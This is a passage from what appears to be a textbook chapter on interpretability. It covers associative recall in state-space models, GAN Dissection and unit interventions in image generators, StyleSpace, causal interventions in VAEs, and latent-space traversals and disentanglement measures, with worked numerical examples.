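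If the key vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, multiplying the memory by a key returns only the value stored under that key. For example, suppose the values are single numbers and the keys are $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$. Storing 6 under A and 3 under B gives the memory $(6, 3)$, and multiplying it by B returns 3. A third key can't be perpendicular to both A and B in two dimensions. Storing 7 under $C = (0.6, 0.8)$ changes the memory to $(10.2, 8.6)$, and B now returns 8.6 instead of 3 because C adds $0.8 \times 7 = 5.6$.

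A space with many dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular keys, so each leak is small. The model also stores values as vectors and only has to pick the best match from its vocabulary. Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, a standard way for software to store key–value pairs in limited space.

Koren and colleagues then checked whether training produces this mechanism. They couldn't tell from the individual weight matrices, because rotating one and undoing the rotation in the next leaves the model unchanged, as with an autoencoder's code. They therefore examined matrix products that such rotations don't change. In a trained linear model, these products had almost exactly the predicted structure, which compares the current symbol with stored keys and outputs the stored values. Projecting the random-looking memory back onto the vocabulary produced a readable table with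 marks at the correct pairs. Recall failed completely when they removed the convolution.

This account makes predictions about capacity. For a layer with embedding size $D$ and state size $N$, a vocabulary of $V$ symbols and $N_f$ stored pairs, the probability of correct recall on a single query is about

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $N = 16$, $D = 64$, 1,024 symbols and 16 pairs, the formula gives 97 per cent. Doubling the vocabulary lowers this only to 96 per cent, while storing 64 pairs instead of 16 lowers it to 44 per cent.

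Trained models followed the predicted curve closely. Koren and colleagues kept the best of several training runs for each size, so the results show what a model can achieve rather than how a typical run performs. The complete Mamba layer, with its gates and nonlinearities, had a curve of the same shape, but Koren and colleagues had to adjust a constant to make the prediction fit. In pretrained Mamba-2 language models with up to 2.7 billion weights, recall also got worse as the number of pairs grew, and the model with the largest state recalled the most.

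The LaTIM tests pointed to fading as a cause of forgetting, but nothing fades in Koren and colleagues' simplified model, where forgetting happens because stored pairs interfere with each other. Fading and interference could both happen in a full language model, and their analysis doesn't separate the two.

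## Finding and switching units inside an image generator

Attribution methods work on a GAN's discriminator as they do on other image classifiers, but they can only explain why a picture looks real or generated at one stage of training. The training objective, as De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) give it in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, is

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

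where $x$ is a real picture, $z$ is a noise vector, $G(z)$ is the picture that the generator makes from it, and $D$ is the discriminator's output, the probability that a picture is real. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

A picture that is three times as likely among real pictures as among generated ones therefore gets a score of 0.75. If the generator improves until the picture is equally likely in both groups, the picture's score falls to 0.5. In theory, training ends with a perfect generator and a discriminator that returns 0.5 for everything. The discriminator's gradient is then zero, so its saliency map is blank.

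Training rarely gets that far in practice, so the maps usually show something. A developer could use them to see which faults still distinguish generated pictures from real ones, but they don't show how the generator makes a picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied the generator because it has to represent everything needed to produce realistic pictures, while the discriminator only has to learn how real and generated pictures differ.

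### Matching units to objects

Bau and colleagues worked mainly with Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms. Each layer of such a generator receives all its information about the picture from the layer before, so if the picture contains a tree, every layer must contain information about the tree. That information could be in a few units or spread across all of them.

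The method adapts Network Dissection, which compares a classifier's units with regions that human annotators have marked. Nobody has annotated a picture that the generator has only just made, so a segmentation network labels its pixels instead. It recognises 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. For a given unit and a class such as "tree", the method works as follows:

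1. Generate a picture and record the unit's activation map, which is usually smaller than the picture.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the picture.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with those that the segmenter labels as tree.

With $M_u$ for the pixels marked by unit $u$ and $S_c$ for the pixels of class $c$, the overlap score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u \cap S_c|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u \cup S_c|}$$

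Suppose a unit's map has only four values, 0.9 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.7 and 0.1 in the bottom row, and the picture has 4 by 4 pixels. The simplest way to enlarge the map is to let each value fill a 2 by 2 block of pixels. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit then marks the left half of the picture, which is 8 pixels. If the segmenter finds 6 tree pixels and 5 of them are in the left half, the intersection is 5 and the union is $8 + 6 - 5 = 9$, so the overlap for this picture is $5/9 \approx 0.56$. In a second picture, the unit marks 4 pixels but there is no tree. The method averages the intersections and unions across pictures before dividing, so the score for both pictures together is $5/(9+4) \approx 0.38$. Responding where there are no trees lowers the unit's score because it enlarges the union but not the intersection.

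Unlike Network Dissection, GAN Dissection chooses a separate threshold for each pair of unit and class, using separate pictures. The chosen threshold maximises the information that the mask and the segmentation share, as a proportion of their combined information. A unit matches a class if their overlap exceeds 0.05 and the mask correctly classifies more than 75 per cent of the pixels.

In a generator of dining rooms, one unit had an overlap of 0.34 with tables. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit doesn't simply respond to one texture or outline. A unit in a living-room generator had an overlap of 0.29 with sofas. These scores are similar to those of the best classifier units, which a critic of Network Dissection considered low. In the same layer as the dining-room unit, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in the same layer as the living-room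 unit, 65 of 512 matched sofas.

The concepts that units match also depend on the layer. Bau and colleagues compared the 14 convolutional layers of a living-room generator. In the first layer, almost no units matched objects, though two tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 contained many units that matched objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onwards most units matched materials, edges and colours. This order is roughly the reverse of that in a classifier, where edges and textures come first.

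The number of matches also rose as the generators got better. Giving the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of pictures made the generated pictures more realistic and increased the number of different objects, parts and materials with a matching unit by more than 40 per cent.

### Units that the segmenter can't name

The method can only find concepts that the segmenter can label. To measure how much it misses, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator in a word or two, based on the pictures that activated the unit most. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these units a confident label, and in a second survey most raters accepted 149 of those labels.

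People could interpret the other 47 units, but these had no confident label. One responds to the white stripes above and below a letterboxed picture, for which the segmenter has no class. Counting matched units therefore underestimates how many units a person could interpret.

A label that people rejected could still be right, because they saw only the 20 pictures that activated the unit most strongly. One unit seemed to respond to sofas in those 20, but across 1,000 pictures it responded mostly to ceilings.

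The segmenter is also unreliable on pictures unlike the photographs it was trained on. WGAN-GP, an older bedroom generator, produced distorted pictures, and some of its units appeared to match "sky", "ground" and "building". These labels disappeared when Bau and colleagues left out the units most active in unrealistic pictures.

### Switching units off and on

A unit that matches trees might still have no effect on whether the generator draws them. To find out, Bau and colleagues intervened on sets of units, much as Lakretz and colleagues did on single units of an LSTM. They switched a set off by forcing its activations to zero, and switched it on by forcing each activation to a constant $k$, its average value in places where the object appears. The segmenter then measured how much of the object was in each picture. The average causal effect of a set of units $U$ on class $c$ is

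$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where $s_c$ is 1 at places where the segmenter finds the class and 0 elsewhere. To compare rare and common objects, they divide the result by how often the class normally appears.

Suppose trees normally cover 10 per cent of the places tested, 30 per cent with the units on and 4 per cent with them off. The difference between on and off is 26 percentage points, and dividing by the normal 10 gives a causal effect of 2.6. Switching the units on contributes 2.0 of this, and switching them off contributes 0.6. Another set of units could also score 2.6 if trees covered 36 per cent with the units on and stayed at 10 per cent with them off. It therefore helps to look at the two contributions separately, and for removal Bau and colleagues report the share of an object's pixels that disappeared.

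Single units usually have little effect, so the next step is to find a good set. A layer of 512 units has about $4 \times 10^{35}$ different sets of 20, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit a dial $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 and allow partial interventions. With $r$ for a unit's normal activation, the two forced values are

$$r_{\text{off}} = (1-\alpha)\,r, \qquad r_{\text{on}} = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,r$$

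For example, if a unit's normal activation is 4, its constant is 10 and its dial is at 0.5, then "off" means 2 and "on" means 7. Gradient descent adjusts all the dials together to maximise

$$\delta_{\alpha \to c} - \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2$$

The second term penalises high dial settings, so a unit keeps one only if it increases the causal effect. The search starts with each dial set in proportion to its unit's overlap score. It tests equal numbers of places where the object is present and places where it is absent but would appear if every unit in the layer were set to its constant. When the search ends, the method keeps the 20 units with the highest settings and uses them for every picture.

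### Trees, tables and windows

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) removed the 20 units most specific to trees from a generator of church images. Across 10,000 generated images, the trees became fewer and smaller, and the area they covered fell by 53.3 per cent. The buildings stayed in place, and the generator drew plausible walls and windows where the trees had been. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units could also produce trees.

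In a generator of conference rooms, switching off a set of 20 units for people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects. Switching off the sets for tables and chairs made these objects smaller and sparser but rarely removed them. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, and in some scenes similar objects such as paintings took their place.

Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of removing an object depends on how optional it was in the pictures the generator learned from. Conference rooms need chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so nearly every training picture of these rooms contains those objects. But the experiments always switched off 20 units, so an object might also survive because it depends on more than 20. The living-room generator has 65 sofa units, so this can easily happen. To separate the two explanations,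 researchers would have to keep switching off more units and check whether the object disappears while the rest of the room stays intact.

### Removing units that cause artefacts

Some units are most active in pictures with visible artefacts. Bau and colleagues checked the 512 units in a layer by looking at the ten pictures, out of a sample of 1,000, that activated each unit most. In about ten minutes, they found 20 units whose pictures had obvious artefacts. Switching these 20 off removed the artefacts and left the rest of the picture unchanged.

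They measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures after an image classifier has converted them into features. A lower distance is better. They also asked people whether the altered picture looked more realistic than the original. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of the same work, gives different numbers.

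| Generator | FID, 2018 paper | Preferred to original, 2018 paper | FID, 2019 summary | Preferred to original, 2019 summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | | 52.87 | |
| Without 20 artefact units | 27.14 | 72.4% | 32.11 | 79.0% |
| Without 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% | 52.27 | 50.8% |

The summary doesn't explain the difference, but the distance falls by almost 40 per cent in both versions, and removing random units has almost no effect. However, the test used generated pictures that strongly activated the artefact units and so were likely to be faulty. The average gain over all of the generator's pictures is probably smaller.

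The search can also be automated by calculating a separate FID for each unit from the 10,000 pictures, out of 200,000, that activate it most. Ten of the 20 units with the worst FIDs were also on the list made by people.

### Why no door appears in the sky

Inserting an object can show what the generator has learned about where that object belongs. Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units in generated pictures of churches, one location at a time. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, material and orientation suited the wall. It worked particularly well where there was already a window. Switching on the same units in the sky or on a tree produced no door.

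Bau and colleagues then traced how much the intervention changed each later layer. The change grew until layer 12 and was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. So the later layers respond to door units differently depending on the surroundings, but the researchers couldn't say how these layers suppress a door in the sky.

They interpret this as the generator enforcing a relationship between objects. Another possibility is that the intervention creates a state the generator never reaches by itself. The forced value is normal for a door unit, because it is the unit's average where doors appear. But the other units at that location still have values for sky, and the two may never have occurred together in training. Later layers might then fail to draw a door because they were not trained on this combination, even if they have learned no rule about doors. Forcing a unit to zero can cause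 the same problem if its activation in ordinary pictures never gets close to zero.

### Objects that the generator leaves out

Switching units on or off can't reveal what a generator never draws, because there may be no unit for it. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for missing objects by segmenting 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real ones, then comparing the average area each object class covered. A church generator drew too few people, cars and fences. A bedroom generator left out objects including people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

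They also summarise all the differences in one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

$$\lVert\mu_g - \mu_t\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ contain the average area of each class in the generated and training pictures, and $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ contain the variances and covariances of those areas. With only one class, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, a later design. Even StyleGAN's pictures had too few doors, wardrobes and people. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs differed only slightly, so the larger gaps aren't sampling noise.

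A low count has two possible causes. The generator might leave people out, or it might draw them so badly that the segmenter doesn't recognise them. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took real photographs of the missing objects and searched for the closest picture the generator could make. Searching for a noise vector that reproduces a photograph fails for a generator with this many layers, so they searched for the activations $r$ of an intermediate layer instead:

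$$r^* = \arg\min_r\; \ell\big(G_f(r),\, x\big)$$

where $G_f$ stands for the later layers of the generator, $x$ is the photograph and $\ell$ measures how different two pictures are. Every picture that the full generator can make is also one that its later layers can make. If the later layers can't produce something, the full generator can't either.

In the resulting pictures, large human figures were missing, and the generator had continued the scene as if nobody had been there. The parallel lines of a fence disappeared in the same way. The generator had therefore left these objects out rather than drawn them badly.

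The argument is strict only if the search finds the best possible $r$, which nobody can guarantee. The search also includes a penalty that keeps $r$ close to what the earlier layers would produce. The method did rebuild generated pictures almost perfectly, but the generator can certainly make those pictures, so this test doesn't rule out that the search missed a possible reconstruction of a person.

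### One style parameter at a time

StyleGAN2's style parameters are a more convenient place to intervene. The network first converts the noise vector into an intermediate code of 512 numbers. Each layer then turns this code into style parameters, one per channel, which control how strongly the channel varies. A generator of 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images has 6,048 style parameters for its feature maps and another 3,040 for the steps that convert features into colours. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) changed these parameters one at a time in *StyleSpace Analysis*.

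To find parameters with a local effect, the researchers mapped how strongly a small change in one parameter would change each region of the picture. Unlike an ordinary saliency map, this map relates a single internal variable to many output pixels. They thresholded the map and compared it with segmented regions such as hair or mouth. They counted a parameter as local if its map had its highest overlap with the same region in most of 1,000 pictures, and at least twice as often as with any other region.

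| Generator | Style parameters tested | Local parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% |

Some of these parameters allow very fine control. In the ear region of a face, separate parameters change whether the ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it wears an earring. But a local effect isn't necessarily meaningful. Wu and colleagues themselves judged whether the ten most local parameters for each region of the face were meaningful. They considered all ten meaningful for the eyebrows but only four for the ears, and they acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

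They also searched for parameters that control a particular attribute, such as grey hair, using example pictures that have it. They expressed each example's parameter as a number of standard deviations from the average over all generated pictures, then calculated

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

where $\mu_u$ is the average of these deviations over the examples for parameter $u$, and $\sigma_u$ is their spread. If a parameter is on average 3 standard deviations above normal in pictures of grey-haired people, with a spread of 0.5, it scores 6. With a spread of 3 it would score only 1, because it is high in some examples and normal in others.

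Wu and colleagues then inspected the 30 highest-scoring parameters for each of 26 attributes. They found at least one parameter that controlled the attribute in 16 cases, and in 14 of these the top-ranked parameter did so. For the other ten attributes, such as "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", no single parameter was enough. These attributes involve several features of the face, so they probably depend on several parameters.

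Even so, single style parameters are easier to interpret than single entries of the codes they come from. The style parameters scored 0.75 out of 1 for how far each one captures only one attribute, compared with 0.54 for the intermediate code and 0.31 for the noise vector. Wu and colleagues point out that an entry of the intermediate code affects the parameters of a whole layer, while a style parameter affects one channel. In tests with three attributes, changing single parameters also disturbed other attributes less than moving the code along a direction in latent space. Both comparisons rely on classifiers to recognise the attributes, so they miss side effects that no classifier covers.

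Wu and colleagues also found direct evidence that unnatural internal values cause problems. Editing a real photograph requires first finding parameters that reproduce it. Searching over all the style parameters separately gave the most accurate copies, but editing those copies produced the most artefacts. Restricting the search to the intermediate code gave less accurate copies that were easier to edit. The unrestricted search can reach combinations of parameters that the generator never produces by itself, and changing a parameter in such a combination shows little about how the generator normally works. To reduce the artefacts, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder to provide a starting point for the search and limited it to 50 steps.

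### Interventions in variational autoencoders

The decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) is also an image generator, and researchers can set the entries of its code to chosen values. Two preprints by the same team intervene on VAEs systematically. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) trained six types of VAE on five image datasets, with three random starts each, for a total of 90 runs. They changed the input, changed single entries of the code, copied activations from one input's run into another's, and measured how much of an input's effect passes through each layer.

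Their main measure, causal effect strength, doesn't use a segmenter. They vary one entry of the code from −3 to +3 and add up the squared changes in the pixels. The scores are hard to interpret because a faint change across the whole picture can score higher than a new object. An entry that makes a small object appear, changing 10 pixels by 1 each, scores 10, while one that brightens all 4,096 pixels by a barely visible 0.1 scores about 41.

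Roy and colleagues report a trade-off between effect strength and disentanglement. The evidence comes mainly from the β-VAE, which multiplies the usual penalty on the codes by a factor β, here 4. On dSprites, a set of simple white shapes, the β-VAE scored higher than the plain VAE for disentanglement (0.305 against 0.100) but lower for average effect strength (5.02 against 8.23). Across types of VAE, the two measures correlated at −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes, a set of coloured 3D scenes.

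These correlations rest on very few data points. The first uses the averages of five types of VAE. The second matches the published averages only if DIP-VAE-II is left out, and with all five types it is about −0.92. One of the five, the β-TC-VAE, ran with all its weights set to 1, which makes its training objective the same as the plain VAE's, so it isn't an independent case. On the other two datasets where the correlation could be calculated, it was positive and not statistically significant. A separate test on dSprites provides better support, at least for the β-VAE, though it used only one random start. As β rose from 1 to 16, effect strength fell steadily from 8.1 to 3.1, while disentanglement rose from 0.09 to 0.57 with one dip.

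Some of the broader claims don't fit the paper's own tables. Roy and colleagues say the β-VAE gets worse when the data have nearly as many underlying factors as the code has entries. But it got worse on SmallNORB and improved on dSprites, though both have five factors. They also say that interventions have almost no effect on VQ-VAE, an autoencoder whose codes come from a fixed list. The effect strength was indeed only 0.17 on dSprites, but it was 9.42 on 3DShapes.

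*Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) first corrects a weakness of the earlier measure. An entry that normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 never gets near 3, which is 30 standard deviations from its average. A large effect at that value would be little evidence of how the model normally behaves. The new measure therefore varies each entry over three of its own standard deviations in each direction.

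They then compared five types of VAE on dSprites and four tabular datasets, again with three random starts, and concluded that findings from images don't transfer to tabular data. The β-VAE is again the most striking case. The table shows its effect strength and reconstruction error next to those of the plain VAE.

| Dataset | Effect strength, plain VAE | Effect strength, β-VAE | Error, plain VAE | Error, β-VAE |
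|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.477 | 0.951 |
| Credit default | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| Bank marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
| Wine quality | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| dSprites (images) | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.246 | 0.260 |

On the income data, changing the code had almost no effect on the β-VAE's output because the model had failed to learn to use its code. The same problem occurred to a lesser degree elsewhere. Over all 75 runs, effect strength and reconstruction error had a correlation of −0.886. Roy and colleagues argue that the strong penalty weakens the effects by making reconstruction worse. This is plausible, but it would mean that the training failed rather than the explanation method.

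The design also can't show that tables are the cause. Roy and colleagues tried only one value of β, and a smaller one might have worked well on tables. The only images were the artificial shapes of dSprites, which also differ from the tables in size, with 4,096 pixels compared to 11 to about 100 columns.

Modularity measures how far different groups of input features affect different entries of the code. According to the abstract, it is about 50 per cent lower for tables than for images, but the averages in the paper are 0.092 for tables and 0.125 for images, which is only 26 per cent lower. The score also depends on how people group the features. Over all the models, groups chosen for their meaning scored 0.099 and random groups scored 0.080, so most of the score did not depend on what the groups meant.

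Roy and colleagues learned nothing about individual layers from the test of how much of an effect passes through each one. The test freezes one layer at its original values, changes the input and measures how much of the effect disappears. In these encoders, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so freezing any layer blocks the entire change. The result was therefore close to 100 per cent for every layer on every dataset. The researchers recognise this and suggest using the test on networks where information can take more than one route.

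## Moving through the latent space of autoencoders and GANs

One can attribute a GAN's picture to the random numbers it came from, much as one attributes a class score to pixels. This requires a single number to explain, and Li, Tao and colleagues (2020) used a separate classifier's score in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*. Their generator produced small pictures of clothes from 100 random numbers. They changed one random number at a time and recorded how much the classifier's score for a class such as "sandal" changed. Only a few random numbers had a large effect on each class. A second search, which changed all the random numbers together, found sets that overlapped with the first by 75 per cent on average.

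But a person learns little from knowing that the 37th number did most to produce a sandal. Unlike a highlighted pixel, which a person can see is part of a strap or a sole, the 37th number is only a position in a list, and an arbitrary one. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, point out that the noise has the same distribution in every direction, so its axes are no more special than directions chosen at random. As with an autoencoder's code, rotating the noise and having the next layer undo the rotation would leave the range of pictures unchanged but make different numbers important.

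Researchers therefore usually change the code and look at what happens to the picture.

### Traversals and the generator's Jacobian

A traversal is a row of pictures that the generator produces as the code moves along a straight line. The row shows $G(z + \alpha u)$ for several values of $\alpha$, such as −3 to 3, where $G$ is the generator (or the decoder of an autoencoder), $z$ is the code and $u$ is a direction. If $u$ is one of the axes, only one entry of the code changes. A person then describes what changes along the row, for example that the face turns to the left.

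The generator's Jacobian describes every possible traversal for very small steps. It is the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial G_i/\partial z_j$, with one row for each pixel $i$ and one column for each code entry $j$, and

$$G(z + \alpha u) \approx G(z) + \alpha J u$$

Suppose a generator draws three pixels from two numbers, $G(z) = (z_1,\; z_1 + z_2,\; z_2^2)$. At $z = (1, 2)$ its Jacobian is

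$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the gradient of one pixel with respect to the code, which is the attribution that people can't interpret. Each column has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. The second column shows that raising $z_2$ brightens the second pixel a little and the third a lot.

The Jacobian is accurate only near the code where it is computed. At $z_2 = 0$ the third pixel's derivative is zero, but in a traversal from $z_2 = -2$ to $z_2 = 2$ this pixel would fade from 4 to 0 and then brighten again.

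A traversal needs no baseline, and every change in the output is caused by the change in the code. Choosing a direction is the hard part, because most directions in a space of several hundred dimensions change many things at once. One can either train a model so that each axis changes one thing or search an existing model for directions that do. Researchers have mostly taken the first approach with autoencoders and the second with GANs.

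### How the β-VAE favours some axes

The encoder of a variational autoencoder returns a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each code entry, and training draws the entry at random from that normal distribution, $q(z_j|x)$. The β-VAE maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j|x)\,\|\,N(0,1)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the usual penalty on the code, multiplied by β. Before this multiplication, the penalty for one entry is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2)$. It is zero if the entry does not depend on the picture ($\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$) and grows as the entry becomes more precise. If the codes of the whole dataset follow a standard normal distribution, the average penalty for an entry with a fixed $\sigma$ is $-\ln\sigma$.

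This can favour separate axes. Suppose the decoder needs a shape's size with a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.9 is enough for its brightness. With one entry for each, the penalty is $-\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.9 \approx 2.4$. Rotating the code by 45 degrees mixes size and brightness in both entries. Both then need a standard deviation of 0.1 to keep the size precise, and the penalty rises to $-2\ln 0.1 \approx 4.6$. A larger β gives this difference more weight.

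If size and brightness need the same precision, however, both arrangements have the same penalty. The β-VAE therefore favors some axes over others based on how precisely the decoder needs each direction, but a person might divide up the picture differently.

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) instead splits the penalty into three terms and gives extra weight to only one, the total correlation $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,\prod_j q(z_j))$, which is zero when the code entries are statistically independent across the dataset. The resulting model is the β-TCVAE.

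### Two measures of disentanglement

Most early work judged disentanglement by looking at traversals. The paper that introduced the β-TCVAE also proposed a numerical measure, the mutual information gap (MIG). It requires a dataset whose true factors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are known, such as the size and position of a drawn shape. The mutual information $I(z_j; v_k)$ is the amount by which knowing entry $z_j$ reduces uncertainty about factor $v_k$, and the entropy $H(v_k)$ is the total uncertainty about that factor. The measure is

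$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j_k}; v_k) - \max_{j\neq j_k} I(z_j; v_k)\Big)$$

where $j_k$ is the entry with the most information about factor $k$. The measure is high if a single entry holds each factor and no other entry comes close. As *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) explains, this expresses the ideal that each factor is encoded in exactly one entry.

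A measure called DCI Disentanglement starts from the entries instead. It trains a model to predict the factors from the code and records the importance $R_{jk}$ of entry $j$ for factor $k$. Each entry then gets the score

$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^K P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk}, \qquad P_{jk} = \frac{R_{jk}}{\sum_l R_{jl}}$$

which is 1 if the entry matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The final score is an average in which more important entries count for more.

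The table applies both measures to four made-up codes for size and brightness. For simplicity, it uses the same numbers for importance and for the share of a factor's entropy that an entry explains.

| Code | Entry 1 (size, brightness) | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per entry | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Both factors in both entries | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | – | 0 | 0 |
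| Both factors in one entry | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0 | – | 0.9 | 0 |
| Size in two entries | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third code gets a high MIG even though a traversal of its first entry would change size and brightness together. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that this happens in practice. On simple data, a large β can push all the factors into one entry, so the paper excludes such models from its results.

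A low score can be ambiguous too. The SAP score resembles MIG but uses the difference in how well the two best entries predict a factor. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows that this difference falls to zero when the encoder stops passing on information, so an empty code and a thoroughly mixed one can get the same score. The paper also notes that MIG can become unstable for continuous factors. For example, a factor spread evenly over an interval of length 1 has a differential entropy of zero, which MIG would have to divide by.

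### Why data alone can't fix the axes

The measures need known factors, but training without labels is meant to work without them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the data alone can't determine the right axes.

A rotation shows why. Suppose that $z_1$ is the size of a shape and $z_2$ its brightness, both measured from their averages, and that they are independent with standard normal distributions. Now define

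$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The two coordinates of $\hat z$ are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first rotates $\hat z$ back to $z$ produces the same pictures, with the same probabilities, as a decoder that starts from $z$. But raising $\hat z_1$ by 1.41 raises size and brightness by 1 each. No one can tell from the pictures alone, however many there are, whether $z$ or $\hat z$ produced them.

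The theorem covers any set of independent factors with a probability density, not only normally distributed ones. There are infinitely many ways to convert the factors into new variables that have the same distribution and each depend on all the original factors. For example, uniform factors can be converted to normal ones, rotated and converted back to uniform.

An unsupervised method can still find the right axes if it has a bias that happens to suit the data, such as the precision penalty of the β-VAE. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem does not account for the structure of real data, and that some models may naturally find the true factors.

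Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out how often this works. They combined six training methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts on seven datasets of mostly artificial pictures. The method explained 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random start accounted for the rest. A model with a bad setting and a lucky start often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky start.

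A user who trains 50 models would therefore want to pick the best, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to do so without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free scores helped little. The researchers also tested whether a setting that scored well once would do so again. When only the random start changed, a setting chosen for its high score did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7 per cent of trials. When the dataset and the measure both changed at random, this fell to 54.9 per cent.

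These results come from experiments on small images with a fixed range of settings, so a particular method might do better with more tuning. But tuning to improve a disentanglement score uses the labels that the method is meant to avoid.

### Saliency maps of disentangled entries

If training does separate the factors, an attribution map for each code entry might show which factor it holds. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on MNIST digits and on dSprites, the set of simple white shapes. On each dataset they trained 120 variational autoencoders, with 20 β-VAEs and 20 β-TCVAEs at each of three values of β (1, 5 and 10). They computed a saliency map for every entry and measured how strongly the maps of different entries correlated. If more disentanglement makes the entries depend on different pixels, this correlation should fall as β rises.

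On MNIST, the maps became slightly less alike as β rose, but the rank correlation of −.15 is small enough to be chance for 120 models. On dSprites, the maps became more alike as β rose, with a rank correlation of .43.

The dSprites result makes sense because separate factors can depend on the same pixels. For a white bar on a black background, position is the average of the left and right edges, and width is the difference between them. An encoder needs the pixels at the edges to measure either factor, and gets little information from those in the middle of the bar or far away from it. The maps for position and width would therefore look the same apart from their signs. A traversal would distinguish the two factors, because the bar slides when position varies and widens when width does.

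Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined the model whose entries had the least similar saliency maps. On dSprites, one entry's map marked the inside of a square in one picture and only the edges of a square in another. They conclude that disentanglement may be the wrong approach for anyone who wants to identify an entry by its saliency map. They used the penalty strength β as a proxy for the degree of disentanglement, but it is a rough one, since Locatello and colleagues found no penalty strength that worked consistently across datasets. The bar example, however, doesn't depend on β and applies even to a perfectly disentangled model.

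### Finding directions in a trained GAN

Developers rarely retrain a large GAN just to get better latent axes. Four methods instead look for useful directions in the latent space of a generator whose weights stay fixed. They differ mainly in what they use to choose a direction: labels, the variation between codes, the generator's weights, or a second network.

**Labelled examples.** Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced InterFaceGAN. It generates many faces, scores each one for an attribute such as smiling, and trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the code. The classifier divides the latent space with a flat boundary, and the direction $n$ perpendicular to that boundary becomes the editing direction:

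$$z_{\text{edit}} = z + \alpha n$$
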